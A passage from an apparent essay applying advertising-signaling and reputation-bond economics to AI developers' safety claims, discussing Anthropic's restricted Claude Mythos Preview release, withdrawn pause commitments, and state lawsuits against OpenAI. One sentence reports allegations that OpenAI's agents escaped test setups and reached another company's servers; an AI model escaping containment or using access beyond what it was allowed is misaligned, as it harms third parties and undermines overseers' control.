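To gauge the size of the effect, suppose in the earlier example that the number of contracts at each price is multiplied by the square root of the developer's advertising spending. If customers could tell the developers apart, both would spend 64 on advertising. If they cannot, the careless developer still spends 64, but the careful one cuts its spending to about 15.5 and raises its price from 6 to about 7.19. A careless developer that copied this would earn more on each contract but reach so few customers that it would gain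 nothing overall.

This is the opposite of what Nelson predicted. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a good firm that burns money on advertising stops once customers know its product. In Bagwell and Overgaard's, a good firm starts with a high price and little advertising, then charges less and advertises more as the product matures. By Bagwell and Overgaard's reasoning, an AI developer with expensive safeguards might look more careful if it visibly declined to chase new users. But a developer with no money for marketing also advertises very little. In Bagwell and Overgaard's model, customers can rule out that explanation because the good firm also charges a high price and they know what it costs each type of firm to serve them.

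### When outsiders don't know the costs either

Linnemer objects to the assumption that a developer's costs reveal its quality. In the two-type model, a careful developer has running costs of 2 per contract and a careless one has none, so customers who can work out a firm's costs from its price also learn its quality. But the research behind new products is uncertain, and a careless developer may end up with an inefficient system that is expensive to run. When customers have to allow for that possibility, a high price is no longer enough to show that a developer is careful.

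Suppose that a careless developer's unit cost might be either 0 or 4, while the careful developer's is still 2. A price of 8 still deters a careless developer whose cost is 0, but one whose cost is 4 would earn (8 − 4) × 2 = 8 by copying the careful developer and only 4 by admitting that it is careless. A lower price would deter the high-cost developer but attract the zero-cost one, whereas burning money hurts both equally. The careful developer does best by charging 7 and burning 5, which leaves it with 10. It could deter both kinds of careless developer without burning money by charging about 9.24, but that would leave it with only 5.5.

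Now let a careless developer's unit cost be anything from 0 to 4. It could then have the same unit cost as the careful developer, making it what Linnemer calls the "evil twin". No price hurts the twin more than it hurts the careful developer, because both lose the same amount on every lost sale. The careful developer again charges 7, but it now has to burn 6 and keeps 9, the same amount it would earn if customers thought it was careless.

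Linnemer proves that this happens generally. The good firm sets the price at which it sells as many units as its twin, then burns all the extra profit its better quality would otherwise have earned. In the example, the careful developer would earn 16 instead of 9 if customers could see quality. It burns 6 of that extra 7 and loses the other 1 by charging a price of 7 instead of 6. Better firms burn more in this model, so the amount burned reveals their quality, but revealing it doesn't increase their profits.

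I think Linnemer's model is useful for AI because it includes uncertainty about costs. A high price for a new AI system might mean that the developer pays for thorough monitoring, or only that the system is very large and expensive to run. Customers can't easily tell which, so Linnemer's model probably describes a new AI system better than the two-type version does. In Linnemer's model, however, only wasteful spending can complete the proof of safety, and the developer has no financial reason to spend the money.

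### Claude Mythos Preview

For an AI developer, restraint can mean charging a high price, releasing a model late, or releasing it to very few customers. The logic of the one-period model carries over to late or limited release if a careful developer loses less than a careless one by turning a customer away. The 2 per contract in the example could be money spent on safeguards, or it could be the damage that a careful developer expects an additional customer to do and counts as its own loss. A careless developer ignores this damage, so it loses more by waiting.

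In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company provided the model to a group of launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but promised up to $100 million in free usage. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organizations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

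On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Fable 5 came with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology.

#### What Anthropic gave up

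In an October reply to a critic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company first had models of this class in February but waited until June for stronger safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. The restriction was one of nine decisions he listed as commercially costly.

Putting a dollar figure on that lost time requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. Lost Mythos sales overstate the loss, because many of those customers presumably kept paying for older Claude models, and Anthropic avoided the cost of running Mythos for them. But a competitor that catches up during the delay may take customers for years. By October, according to Constantin, Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

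The free usage is easier to value, and it was worth less than the $100 million figure suggests. At the preview's price, $100 million buys 800 billion output tokens. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens (Quartz, 2026), the same output would have cost $40 million. Anthropic's own cost of producing it was probably lower still. The free usage also wasn't burned money in the strict sense, since it paid for security work and introduced large companies to the product.

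A high introductory price that falls by 60 percent within months fits the one-period model's prediction for a good firm. But in that model, the price falls because customers have learned how good the product is, and nobody could have learned in two months how careful Anthropic was. The price may have fallen just because the newer AI model was cheaper to run.

#### Other reasons to hold a model back

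A careless developer might have made the same choice for several reasons. It might have lacked the computing power to serve everybody, in which case it would have lost very little by turning away customers it couldn't serve. Quartz reports that even in June, Anthropic planned to release Fable 5 to subscribers in stages, then remove it from their standard plans until supply caught up with demand. This doesn't prove that there was a shortage in April.

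A careless developer might also have feared lawsuits and angry business partners if criminals had used its model to break into major companies. That fear would come from self-interest and would disappear whenever the victims were unlikely to trace the harm back to the developer. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release is also a very good advertisement for its power. If the publicity later brought in enough customers, the restriction may have cost the developer nothing overall.

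The timing of the release is also hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) points out that it came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The company may have wanted the revenue, or the safeguards may have happened to be ready then, in which case a careful developer would have released the model too. We would expect a June release under either explanation.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US export order shut down some versions of the model in June. Anthropic did not choose this shutdown, so it is no evidence about the company's type; a careless developer would have had to comply too. According to LLM Stats, a website that compares AI models, the April restriction came from concern about the model's offensive abilities and not from Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. A restriction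 that no rule required is better evidence about the developer's type, but weaker evidence about what the developer will do next time, because there is no rule to apply again.

#### What outsiders could infer

The less likely a careless developer would have been to restrict the model, the more the restriction should change an outsider's mind. Suppose she starts out 50 percent confident that the developer is careful, and that a careful developer in Anthropic's position would have restricted the model nine times out of ten. If a careless one would have done so one time in ten, her confidence should rise to 90 percent. If a shortage of computing power, the fear of lawsuits and the free publicity would have persuaded a careless one six times in ten, her confidence should rise only to 60 percent. I think the real case is closer to the second, mainly because the danger was so obvious and the partners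 so important to Anthropic's business.

The inference also covers only one kind of care, since the restriction shows concern about hackers misusing a model. A developer could have that concern and still cut corners when testing whether its models behave safely on their own.

Outsiders also have to see the restraint when it happens. Fortune learned of the model from a data leak in March, and the February date comes from Amodei's account in October. So for the first weeks, Anthropic was giving up sales of a product almost nobody knew existed. The restraint may have been sincere, but it could not have worked as a signal at the time.

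Some of Anthropic's other choices are easier to observe. Amodei's October list included biological safeguards so strict that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Biologists can see when a model refuses to answer, and each refusal loses the company some of their business. Amodei said separately that Anthropic gives up significant short-term revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Those companies can confirm the refusals, though a careless developer might also refuse them to please the US government. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with acting well at substantial cost, but in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he still considers its safety culture inadequate.

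In November 2026 Amodei announced a delay that outsiders could not observe in the same way (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to start training its next model in November but postponed this by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security first. Six weeks may be very expensive for a company in a close race, but a developer whose new data center was running late could announce the same delay without giving anything up. To tell these cases apart, someone outside the company would need to see its original schedule and check that the computers were ready in November.

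## The case that visible spending is a bond against misconduct

A developer that was careful in April can still cut corners in October. Klein and Leffler address this kind of problem by asking what would stop a firm from cheating when it has the chance every year, rather than what kind of firm a customer is dealing with. In their model, brand spending can't reveal that a firm is the good type, because there is no such type, but it can be a sign that the firm has something to lose.

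Klein and Leffler assume that customers get no help from the courts and can punish a firm only by refusing to buy from it again. They also assume that customers share information perfectly, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. But if competition has pushed the price down to cost, the firm earns nothing from its customers and loses nothing when they leave. The price therefore has to include a premium, which they call "protection money". They found the idea in Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

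### The price that makes care pay

Bagwell works out how large the premium has to be. Suppose a developer sells one-year AI contracts, and serving a customer for a year costs $10,000 with proper care and $6,000 without it. Customers learn which service they got only when the year is over, and nobody would knowingly buy the careless one. The interest rate is 25 percent, so a profit of $1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth $4 today.

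If the developer skimps, it saves money this year but loses all its later profits. It will therefore take care as long as

(*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>) × *D* ≤ [(*P* − *c*<sub>H</sub>) × *D* − *A*] / *r*.

Here *c*<sub>H</sub> and *c*<sub>L</sub> are the unit costs with and without care, *D* is the number of contracts, *P* is the price, *A* is what the developer spends on advertising each year, and *r* is the interest rate. The left side is the saving from cheating, and the right side is the present value of the profits the developer would lose. Rearranging gives

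[*P* − *c*<sub>H</sub> − *r*(*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>)] × *D* ≥ *A*.

Without advertising, the price must be at least *c*<sub>H</sub> + *r*(*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>), or 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 11 in thousands of dollars. The table shows, in the same units, what 100 contracts a year are worth to the developer at three prices.

| Price per contract | Takes care every year | Skimps this year, then loses everybody | Advantage of care |
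|---|---|---|---|
| 10.50 | 250 | 450 | −200 |
| 11.00 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 11.50 | 750 | 550 | +200 |

At 10.50 the developer would skimp. Customers who understand this will not buy at that price, so a discount would drive them away.

Now suppose the developer also spends 50 a year on advertising and still sells 100 contracts. The required price rises from 11 to 11.50, because a developer that lost its customers would stop advertising too and so would lose only the profit left after advertising. Advertising that attracts more customers can spread this expense over more contracts, but it can't bring the required price back down to 11.

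Bagwell finds that if customers already know the brand, the firm does best by charging more and advertising less than it would if customers could see quality. Both choices reduce the number of customers it could cheat. The same restraint is optimal in the one-period signaling models, although here the firm has no hidden type to prove.

### What money already spent can do

Suppose the developer spent 300 on a lavish launch last year. That money is gone whether the developer takes care or skimps, so it lowers the figures in both columns of the table by 300 and leaves the last column unchanged. A developer that says it has invested too much in safety to risk a scandal is therefore making a poor argument, unless the investment will also bring in future profits. Klein and Leffler agree that sunk costs don't affect a firm's later conduct, but they think customers can still learn from those costs.

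Customers rarely know a firm's costs, so they can't tell whether a high price contains a premium or reflects inefficiency. A visibly expensive launch can help them. At a price of 11.50, a developer that planned to skimp would earn 550 in its only year. If it spent 600 on the launch, it would lose money, whereas a developer that took care would keep 150. An outsider who sees the 600 can infer that the developer expects to earn more by keeping its customers than by cheating them. To infer this, she needs only a rough upper limit on what one year of cheating could earn.

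Klein and Leffler describe this as a reversal of Nelson's argument. Nelson's good firm advertises more because it has a better product to sell, whereas theirs can afford to advertise because it earns a premium, which also gives it a reason to keep the product good. In their account, firms publicize the fees they pay celebrities, and remind people of earlier commercials with phrases like "as seen on" a famous show, because customers need to estimate the total that the firm has sunk into its brand, which may be much more than this year's advertising.

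Brand spending also explains how a premium can survive competition. At a price of 11, the 100 contracts are worth 500 to a new developer, so others will want to enter the market. They can't undercut the price, because customers distrust anything cheaper, so they compete by spending on their brands until they have spent the whole 500. *The Dissipation of Profits by Brand Name Investment and Entry* (Rogerson, 1985) also studies this process. The firms earn no excess profit over their lifetimes, but each still has future income to lose.

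Klein and Leffler care about how much a firm could sell an asset for if it had to leave the market. A luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop is worth very little elsewhere. An AI developer can rent out or sell much of its computing equipment after a scandal, but not its good name, so a large data center is probably weaker collateral than its cost suggests.

Some brand spending does change the incentive directly, by making demand grow. If a launch campaign causes sales to grow by 10 percent a year for as long as the developer keeps its reputation, the required price in Bagwell's formula falls from 11 to about 10.55. The reduction comes entirely from the additional future customers, because the cost of the campaign still drops out of the comparison.

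Developers may also differ in costs that customers can't see. Suppose one developer has found a way to provide careful service for 8 instead of 10. It could charge as little as 8.50 and still have a reason to take care, but customers who don't know its costs will distrust any price below 11. Klein and Leffler suggested that such a firm might burn money to prove that its costs are low. Rogerson (1986) developed the idea formally in *Advertising as a Signal When Price Guarantees Quality*. Customers could infer from the spending that the developer can provide careful service cheaply, and so will probably be careful.

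### Carelessness that nobody notices

All these figures assume that customers discover cheating within a year. For AI safety, that is probably the least realistic assumption in the model. Suppose a developer that skimps has only a 10 percent chance each year of being found out. It can then expect to save money many times before it loses its customers. We must then divide the interest rate in the price formula by the chance of discovery, so the required price becomes 10 + (0.25 / 0.1) × 4 = 20, twice the cost of careful service.

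The launch also stops being informative. At a price of 11.50, skimping every year until somebody notices is worth about 1,960 and taking care is worth 750, so either plan would cover the 600 cost of the launch.

Klein and Leffler also point out that if everybody knows when a firm will make its last sale, the firm has no reason to behave well in that final period. Customers will expect this and refuse to pay a premium then, which removes the reason to behave well in the period before, and so on back to the start. The bond still works if nobody knows the final date, but it weakens as the end becomes more likely. With prompt discovery of misconduct, a 20 percent chance each year that the market will disappear raises the required price in the example from 11 to 12.25. An AI developer whose managers think the next model may decide the race has a similar reason to care less about its later reputation.

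Selling several products under one name can strengthen the bond if customers who catch the firm cheating on one product stop buying the others. A developer whose chatbot caused a scandal might then lose its business contracts too.

### Anthropic's withdrawn commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause work even if competitors carried on. If those commitments had been part of a bond, the company should have lost customers, investors or staff by dropping them.

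After the change, Anthropic announced its launch partners for Claude Mythos Preview and filed to sell shares, so there is little sign that customers or investors left in large numbers.

This is weak evidence that the change did Anthropic no harm. Anthropic released much stronger models in the same months, and customers who disliked the new policy may still have wanted them. Its sales might have grown faster if it had kept the commitments. Staff could in principle penalize the company by resigning, even if customers did not, since experienced safety researchers are hard to replace and can see more of what happens inside the company. But a resignation is evidence of such a penalty only if the person would have stayed without the change, and outsiders can rarely establish that.

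Customers may also never have relied on the commitments. Klein and Leffler use "contract" to mean what the parties expect to happen, regardless of what anyone promised. A bank that bought Claude to write software and never expected Anthropic to stop training new models therefore lost nothing it had paid for. Some customers may have preferred a supplier that would not pause. Others may have accepted the argument that a developer that stops alone only lets less careful competitors overtake it.

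The organizers of a public statement against Anthropic cited the decision in November 2026, but criticism becomes part of a bond only if customers, investors or potential employees act on it. Anthropic still stands to lose a great deal if one of its models causes a visible disaster. This gives it a reason to prevent disasters, but not the same reason to keep a promise to pause, which it can withdraw before any disaster happens.

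### The states' suits against OpenAI

Courts might impose the penalty that customers don't. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They accuse the company of undermining safety for profit while misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves.

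Florida had already sued in June. According to Orlando Weekly, its lawyers opened the complaint by quoting ChatGPT's parental control policy, "Built with safety in mind", and replying "Not so". Texas has also sued over similar claims, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

A legal penalty for false claims can turn a claim that costs nothing to make into a signal. In the running example, a reputation for care was worth $130 million to the careless developer and $190 million to the careful one. Suppose a court would fine a developer $1 billion for falsely claiming to be careful. If the careless developer thinks it has at least a 13 percent chance of losing in court, it gains nothing by making the claim. If the careful developer has a 2 percent chance of losing by mistake, the claim costs it an expected $20 million. Without the penalty, the careful developer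 would have had to burn $130 million to prove the same thing.

#### How large the penalty might be

Arkansas is seeking $10,000 from OpenAI for each violation, and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The total depends mainly on how a court counts violations. For comparison, Fortune mentions that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' addiction to social media, which would equal 1.8 million violations at $10,000 each.

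Even an $18 billion penalty would be only about 2 percent of OpenAI's valuation, which had risen to more than $850 billion according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. If OpenAI had expected a 10 percent chance of such a penalty, false safety claims would have paid off as long as they added more than about 0.2 percent to the company's value. Delay reduces the threat further. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) dates the suits by 42 attorneys general against Meta to 2023, so Meta had about three years before it settled. At the 25 percent interest rate used above, a fine due in three years is worth about half as much today.

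Stan reports that Arkansas has also asked the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. For a company in a close race, several months without testing could be worse than a large fine. No court had granted such an order when the states filed their suits, and it might be hard to get one from a state court.

#### What a court can check

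Klein and Leffler expect legal penalties to work better than reputation when somebody outside the deal can cheaply specify and measure quality. "Adequate safety testing" is hard to specify, but lawyers can obtain evidence that customers never see. Florida's complaint, for example, cites internal OpenAI documents from 2017 about becoming a for-profit company. If lawsuits also reveal test results and release decisions, they raise the chance that misconduct is discovered, and the bond depends heavily on that chance.

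OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has "industry-leading" protections for different age groups that many other AI products lack. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Outsiders can test some of these protections. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that several in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, according to Fortune. Outsiders can't check in the same way which tests OpenAI ran before a release.

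The threat of legal action may already have changed some companies' behavior. In May, months before the eight suits, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that some chatbot companies had begun to change their policies and practices to prepare for investigations. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, two months after Florida sued, though it may have planned the product anyway.

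Companies can also lower their legal risk without becoming safer. A court can check whether a developer kept a promise to test for a specific number of weeks, so the developer's lawyers may prefer a vague slogan or no promise at all. Disclosing incidents also creates legal risk. Arkansas cites cases in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test setups, including one in July when they gained access to the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI says it will continue to share details of such cases, but a developer that expects every disclosure to appear in a lawsuit has a reason to disclose less.

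## What market data show about advertising and quality

Nelson expected the makers of better products to advertise more, whereas Bagwell and Overgaard described a market in which they advertise less. Economists have tried to test this by comparing brands' advertising spending with their quality. Chenavaz, in *When Does Better Product Quality Imply More Advertising?*, sums up the main result as "little or no systematic relationship". Advertising can still be informative in some markets when the average relationship is near zero, so it matters which markets researchers studied and how they measured quality.

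### Ratings of ordinary brands

*Brands' quality levels, prices, and advertising outlays* (Caves and Greene, 1996) makes the broadest comparison, covering 196 product categories. It uses quality ratings from Consumer Reports, a US magazine that tests products. Within each category, it compares the brands' ranking by quality with their ranking by advertising spending. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

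A single product category provides very little evidence, because if five brands set their advertising budgets at random, the rank correlation with quality would still be 0.5 or higher more than a fifth of the time. Caves and Greene found that advertising and quality were generally uncorrelated across all the categories they studied.

Researchers found a positive correlation between advertising and quality for innovative goods, and for goods that buyers choose partly by inspection and partly from experience. Nichols's *Advertising and quality in the U.S. market for automobiles* reports that the correlation was negative for convenience goods, which are cheap things that people buy often. This fits poorly with Nelson's argument, because repeat purchases should matter most for things people buy every week.

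Caves and Greene suggest that where advertising and quality are positively correlated, the better brands may simply have more features to advertise. Buyers can check those features, so they learn from the advertisement's content rather than its cost. Price was also a weaker guide to quality for innovative goods. That fits Hertzendorf's argument that firms use advertising as a signal only when price reveals nothing about quality, but the advertising of new features would explain the positive correlation just as well.

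Consumer Reports ratings are an imperfect test of money-burning because they combine qualities that buyers can see in the shop with qualities they discover only later, and burned money should reveal only the hidden ones. In a study of running shoes described by Bagwell, Archibald, Haulman and Moody compared advertising for 178 brands with rankings in a runners' magazine. They found that the correlation became significantly stronger after the magazine published its rankings. If shoe companies had been burning money to reveal hidden quality, the correlation should have been strongest before publication, when runners had no rankings to use. Companies with high rankings probably advertised more to publicize them.

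Gerard Tellis and Claes Fornell found a more consistently positive relationship between advertising and quality in data on 749 consumer businesses from 1970 to 1983. Advertising, market share and profit all rose with quality, especially late in a product's life. However, the businesses rated their own quality. The ratings were confidential, so managers had little reason to lie, but those at a profitable market leader may sincerely overrate its products.

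Two reviews draw different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Kirmani and Rao think it generally supports the signaling models, and they cite Caves and Greene's study as part of that support. Bagwell concludes that it does not strongly support a systematic positive relationship between advertising and quality, which is closer to what Caves and Greene found.

### When one use tells a buyer little

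Tellis and Fornell's result is surprising if firms advertise to introduce good new products, because in Milgrom and Roberts's model a good firm stops burning money once customers know how good its product is. The result makes more sense if customers learn about quality slowly.

Horstmann and MacDonald (1994), in *When Is Advertising a Signal of Product Quality?*, studied a market where even a good product sometimes disappoints. In that market, advertising can reveal quality only for established products, and it must leave customers unsure enough that their own experience still affects whether they buy again.

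The running example helps explain why some doubt has to remain. The careless developer keeps only 30 of its 100 customers because the dissatisfied ones leave. Suppose a lavish launch completely convinced customers that a developer was careful. Customers who had a bad year would blame bad luck and renew. Both developers would then keep all 100 customers, so the launch would be worth 100 + 100 = $200 million to each. The careless developer would therefore copy the launch, and customers would be wrong to be convinced by it.

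This problem doesn't arise if careless developers advertise only some of the time. Suppose that established careful developers always advertise heavily and careless ones do so four times in ten. Seeing a developer's advertising should then raise a customer's confidence that it is careful from 50 to 71 percent. Her confidence should rise further, to 88 percent, if the product satisfied her last year, but fall to 26 percent if it didn't, in which case she may well leave despite the advertising.

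Customers would learn even less about safety from a year's experience. Suppose that 99 percent of a careful developer's customers and 97 percent of a careless developer's get through the year without an incident, and that customers who have an incident leave. A year without an incident then raises a customer's confidence that the developer is careful from 50 percent to only 50.5 percent. The reputation is worth $199 million to the careful developer and $197 million to the careless one, so burning money could separate them only if the amount burned were between those two figures.

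Researchers can learn more about these models by following a product from its launch than by comparing brands in a single year, because the models differ on what a good firm should do in the years after launch. *Is advertising a signal of product quality?* (Horstmann and MacDonald, 2003) studies the market for compact disc players from 1983 to 1992.

| Model | While the product is new | Once customers know it |
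|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts, if quality raises unit costs | May charge a high price and burn money on advertising | Stops burning money |
| Bagwell and Overgaard | Charges a high price and may advertise less than a bad firm | Charges less and advertises more |
| Horstmann and MacDonald | Cannot reveal its quality through price or advertising | May reveal it imperfectly through advertising |

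If better players had smaller advertising budgets at launch, for example, that would be evidence against Milgrom and Roberts but not against Bagwell and Overgaard. A study that combined new and old products could find no correlation between advertising and quality even if advertising was informative within each group.

### Cars, and quality that buyers could not look up

Each year car manufacturers advertise many models whose reliability nobody outside the company knows yet. They also spend heavily on advertising. Nichols notes that General Motors alone spent $1.07 billion in the first nine months of 1995.

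Thomas, Shane and Weigelt (1998) estimated the hidden part of a car's quality from its price, as Bagwell explains. They first predicted each model's price from features that buyers can see, such as horsepower, and attributed the remainder to quality that buyers can't see:

actual price = price predicted from visible features + remainder.

Thomas and colleagues found that car models tended to have more advertising the higher their price was relative to what their features suggested. The relationship was weaker for older models, as we would expect if buyers had learned about them by then. Cars that sold better five years after their introduction had received more advertising at the start, which fits the repeat-business effect.

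This is some of the best evidence for Milgrom and Roberts's combination of a high price and heavy advertising. But the remainder measures quality only indirectly, because it could also come from prestige or from attractive styling that the researchers didn't measure.

Price and advertising can even rise together when there is no hidden quality at all. In 1954 Dorfman and Steiner worked out how much a firm should spend on advertising that increases sales directly. Bagwell gives their rule as

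advertising ÷ sales revenue = advertising elasticity ÷ price elasticity.

The advertising elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when advertising increases by 1 percent, and the price elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price increases by 1 percent. Suppose that two equally reliable cars each cost $15,000 to make and have an advertising elasticity of 0.1, but the price elasticity is 4 for the ordinary car and only 2.5 for the fashionable one. The ordinary car will sell for $20,000, and its maker will spend 2.5 percent of revenue on advertising. The fashionable car will sell for $25,000, and its maker will spend 4 percent. Researchers who had no measure of fashion could wrongly attribute the extra $5,000 to hidden quality and interpret the extra advertising as a signal of that quality.

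Chenavaz shows that advertising can also rise or fall with quality when customers know the quality perfectly. In that model, advertising increases sales more when the product is better, which is a reason to advertise a better product more. But a better product may cost more to make, so the firm earns less on each extra sale. Whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on which effect is larger, and signaling plays no part.

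Nichols measured quality more directly, using ratings of new cars. These first appeared a year after a car's introduction, so buyers could not have looked them up when they saw the advertisements. But buyers could look up ratings of earlier models, and a manufacturer might have been advertising mainly to remind them of those.

To separate the two explanations, Nichols controlled for past ratings and examined whether advertising was related to later changes in them. Suppose two manufacturers' previous models both scored 3 out of 5, and their new models will score 3 and 5. If advertising only reminds people of past quality, the manufacturer of the better new car has no reason to spend more. If it does spend more, its advertising contains information that the old ratings did not. Nichols also looked separately at newly introduced models, which had no past ratings.

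He found strong support for signaling, both when he controlled for past quality and when he examined changes in quality. He found no case in which worse cars were advertised more. He also found that advertising informed people about past quality. His design addresses the main weakness of the Consumer Reports comparisons, although some buyers may have learned about a new car from reviews and test drives before its rating came out.

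Even so, a manufacturer could produce Nichols's pattern without burning any money. He points out that the repeat-business effect may lead a good manufacturer to advertise more just to win customers. An attentive buyer could still infer quality from the advertising, but the manufacturer would be paying for extra sales and would have the same reason to advertise even if no buyer drew that inference.

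### Advertising that pays for itself

Unlike burned money, real advertising can let people know that a product exists or make it more prestigious. Daniel Ackerberg tried to separate these two effects using data on households' purchases and their exposure to commercials for Yoplait 150, a new yogurt. If the commercials provided information, they should have affected mainly people who hadn't tried the yogurt, whereas if they added prestige, they should have also affected people who had.

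In Bagwell's summary, Ackerberg found a large informative effect and no significant prestige effect. This counts against the idea that the commercials worked by making the yogurt fashionable. But they could have had the same effect by making shoppers aware of the new yogurt, so the result doesn't show that shoppers took the size of the campaign as evidence of quality. A similar study of laundry detergent, by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane, found that buyers learned much more from using a brand than from its advertising.

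Advertising for prescription drugs directly raises demand. *The Effects of Prescription Drug Advertising on Doctor Visits* (Jin and Iizuka, 2005) combined data on spending on drug advertising to US consumers with national surveys of doctor visits. It found that after regulators clarified the advertising rules in 1997, every additional $28 of advertising led to one more drug visit within 12 months. But the extra visits did not necessarily help the company that advertised. *Direct to Consumer Advertising and Prescription Choice*, also by Jin and Iizuka, studied antihistamines and found that consumer advertising had only a small and insignificant effect on which brand doctors chose. Advertising to doctors had a larger and longer-lasting effect.

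If a brand received a quarter of the extra visits, its manufacturer would pay about $112 for each new patient. A company with a mediocre drug might be willing to pay that, so its commercials would not be evidence that the drug was good.

### Drugs and eye examinations

Prescription drugs are more like credence goods than cars or yogurt are, which makes them more comparable to AI safety. Their quality can still be measured, because government agencies in several countries compare new drugs with existing treatments.

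*Therapeutic Value of Drugs Frequently Marketed Using Direct-to-Consumer Television Advertising* (Patel, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) examined the drugs with the highest US television advertising spending from 2015 to 2021. Agencies in Canada, France or Germany had rated the therapeutic value of 73 of them. Judged by each drug's most favorable rating, only 20, or 27 percent, were rated high. The other 53 accounted for $15.9 billion of the $22.3 billion spent. Patel and colleagues suggest that doctors may recognize and prescribe a valuable drug without advertising, so manufacturers have more reason to advertise the others.

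The low share of highly rated drugs among those advertised counts against signaling only if the share among other drugs is at least as high. A patient would learn nothing about a drug's quality from seeing its commercial if 27 percent of all drugs had high ratings, but the commercial would be mildly good news if only 15 percent did. Patel and colleagues looked only at heavily advertised drugs, so their data don't include this comparison. Within that group, the better drugs had larger television budgets, with a median of $338 million compared with $232 million for the others.

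DiStefano and colleagues examined how manufacturers divided promotional budgets between consumers and doctors. Among 134 top-selling drugs in 2020, the share spent on advertising to consumers was about 14 percentage points higher for drugs with low added benefit than for those with high added benefit. Because these are shares, a manufacturer with a very good drug could still have spent more on consumers in total. AZoLifeSciences' *Promotional spending share allocated to consumer advertising higher for drugs* (2023) lists other limitations: the data covered a single year and left out patient coupons, and the French and Canadian ratings of added benefit may reflect different value judgments.

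A manufacturer with strong clinical evidence may prefer to market to doctors, who are better able than patients to judge that evidence. If so, patients should consider whom a company markets to as well as how much it spends.

John Kwoka studied eye examinations, another service that customers find hard to judge, by comparing US states that restricted advertising by optometrists with states that did not. He measured quality by the length of the examination, although longer examinations are not necessarily better. Bagwell reports that in states that allowed advertising, optometrists who advertised gave lower-quality examinations than those in restrictive states, while optometrists who did not advertise gave higher-quality ones. The advertisers also charged less, so they were probably attracting customers who wanted a cheap, quick examination. Kwoka also suggested that advertising raised average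 quality, but another researcher, who used different measures, disputed this.

### What a test on AI developers would need

For AI developers, a researcher would need each firm's spending by year and a later, independent measure of its safety. As in Nichols's study, the safety measure should contain something that customers could not have known when the developer spent the money. The basic comparison could be

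later safety = *a* + *b* × spending + *c* × earlier public safety record + *d* × revenue + error.

Here *b* is how much safer an outsider should expect a developer to be if it spends more than others with the same record and revenue. The comparison holds revenue fixed because rich firms can afford more of everything. Tellis and Fornell found that advertising, profit and quality rose together, and a large corporate donation might likewise show only that the donor is rich.

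A positive *b* for AI developers would be harder to interpret than one for cars, because safety spending can make an AI system safer, while advertising can't improve a car. If all safety spending were counted as one total, *b* would combine the spending's effect on safety with what it revealed about the developer. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need separate figures for testing, research and branding, which companies have little reason to publish.

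The number of incidents that developers disclose would be a poor measure of safety, because a developer that searches hard for problems and reports them honestly would look worse than one that doesn't. It would be better for outside evaluators to run the same tests on every developer's systems a fixed time after release. They would also need to inspect internal records, since a careless developer could get good results by luck.

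The hardest problem may be the small number of leading developers. With only five, the rankings by spending and by safety would have to be identical, or differ by one swapped pair of neighbors, for the chance of so close a match arising at random to be below 5 percent. More years of data would add little unless the rankings changed.

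## Whether burned money makes announcements more believable

Laboratory experiments have an advantage over market data here because there are only a handful of leading AI developers to compare. The experimenter decides what each seller knows and can check whether buyers drew the right conclusion from its behavior. Experiments can also let sellers make announcements, which most of the models so far leave out, although firms that spend money to impress people nearly always talk as well. An AI developer that pays for a large safety program will also announce it, and the expense might make people believe the announcement.

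### What talk alone can convey

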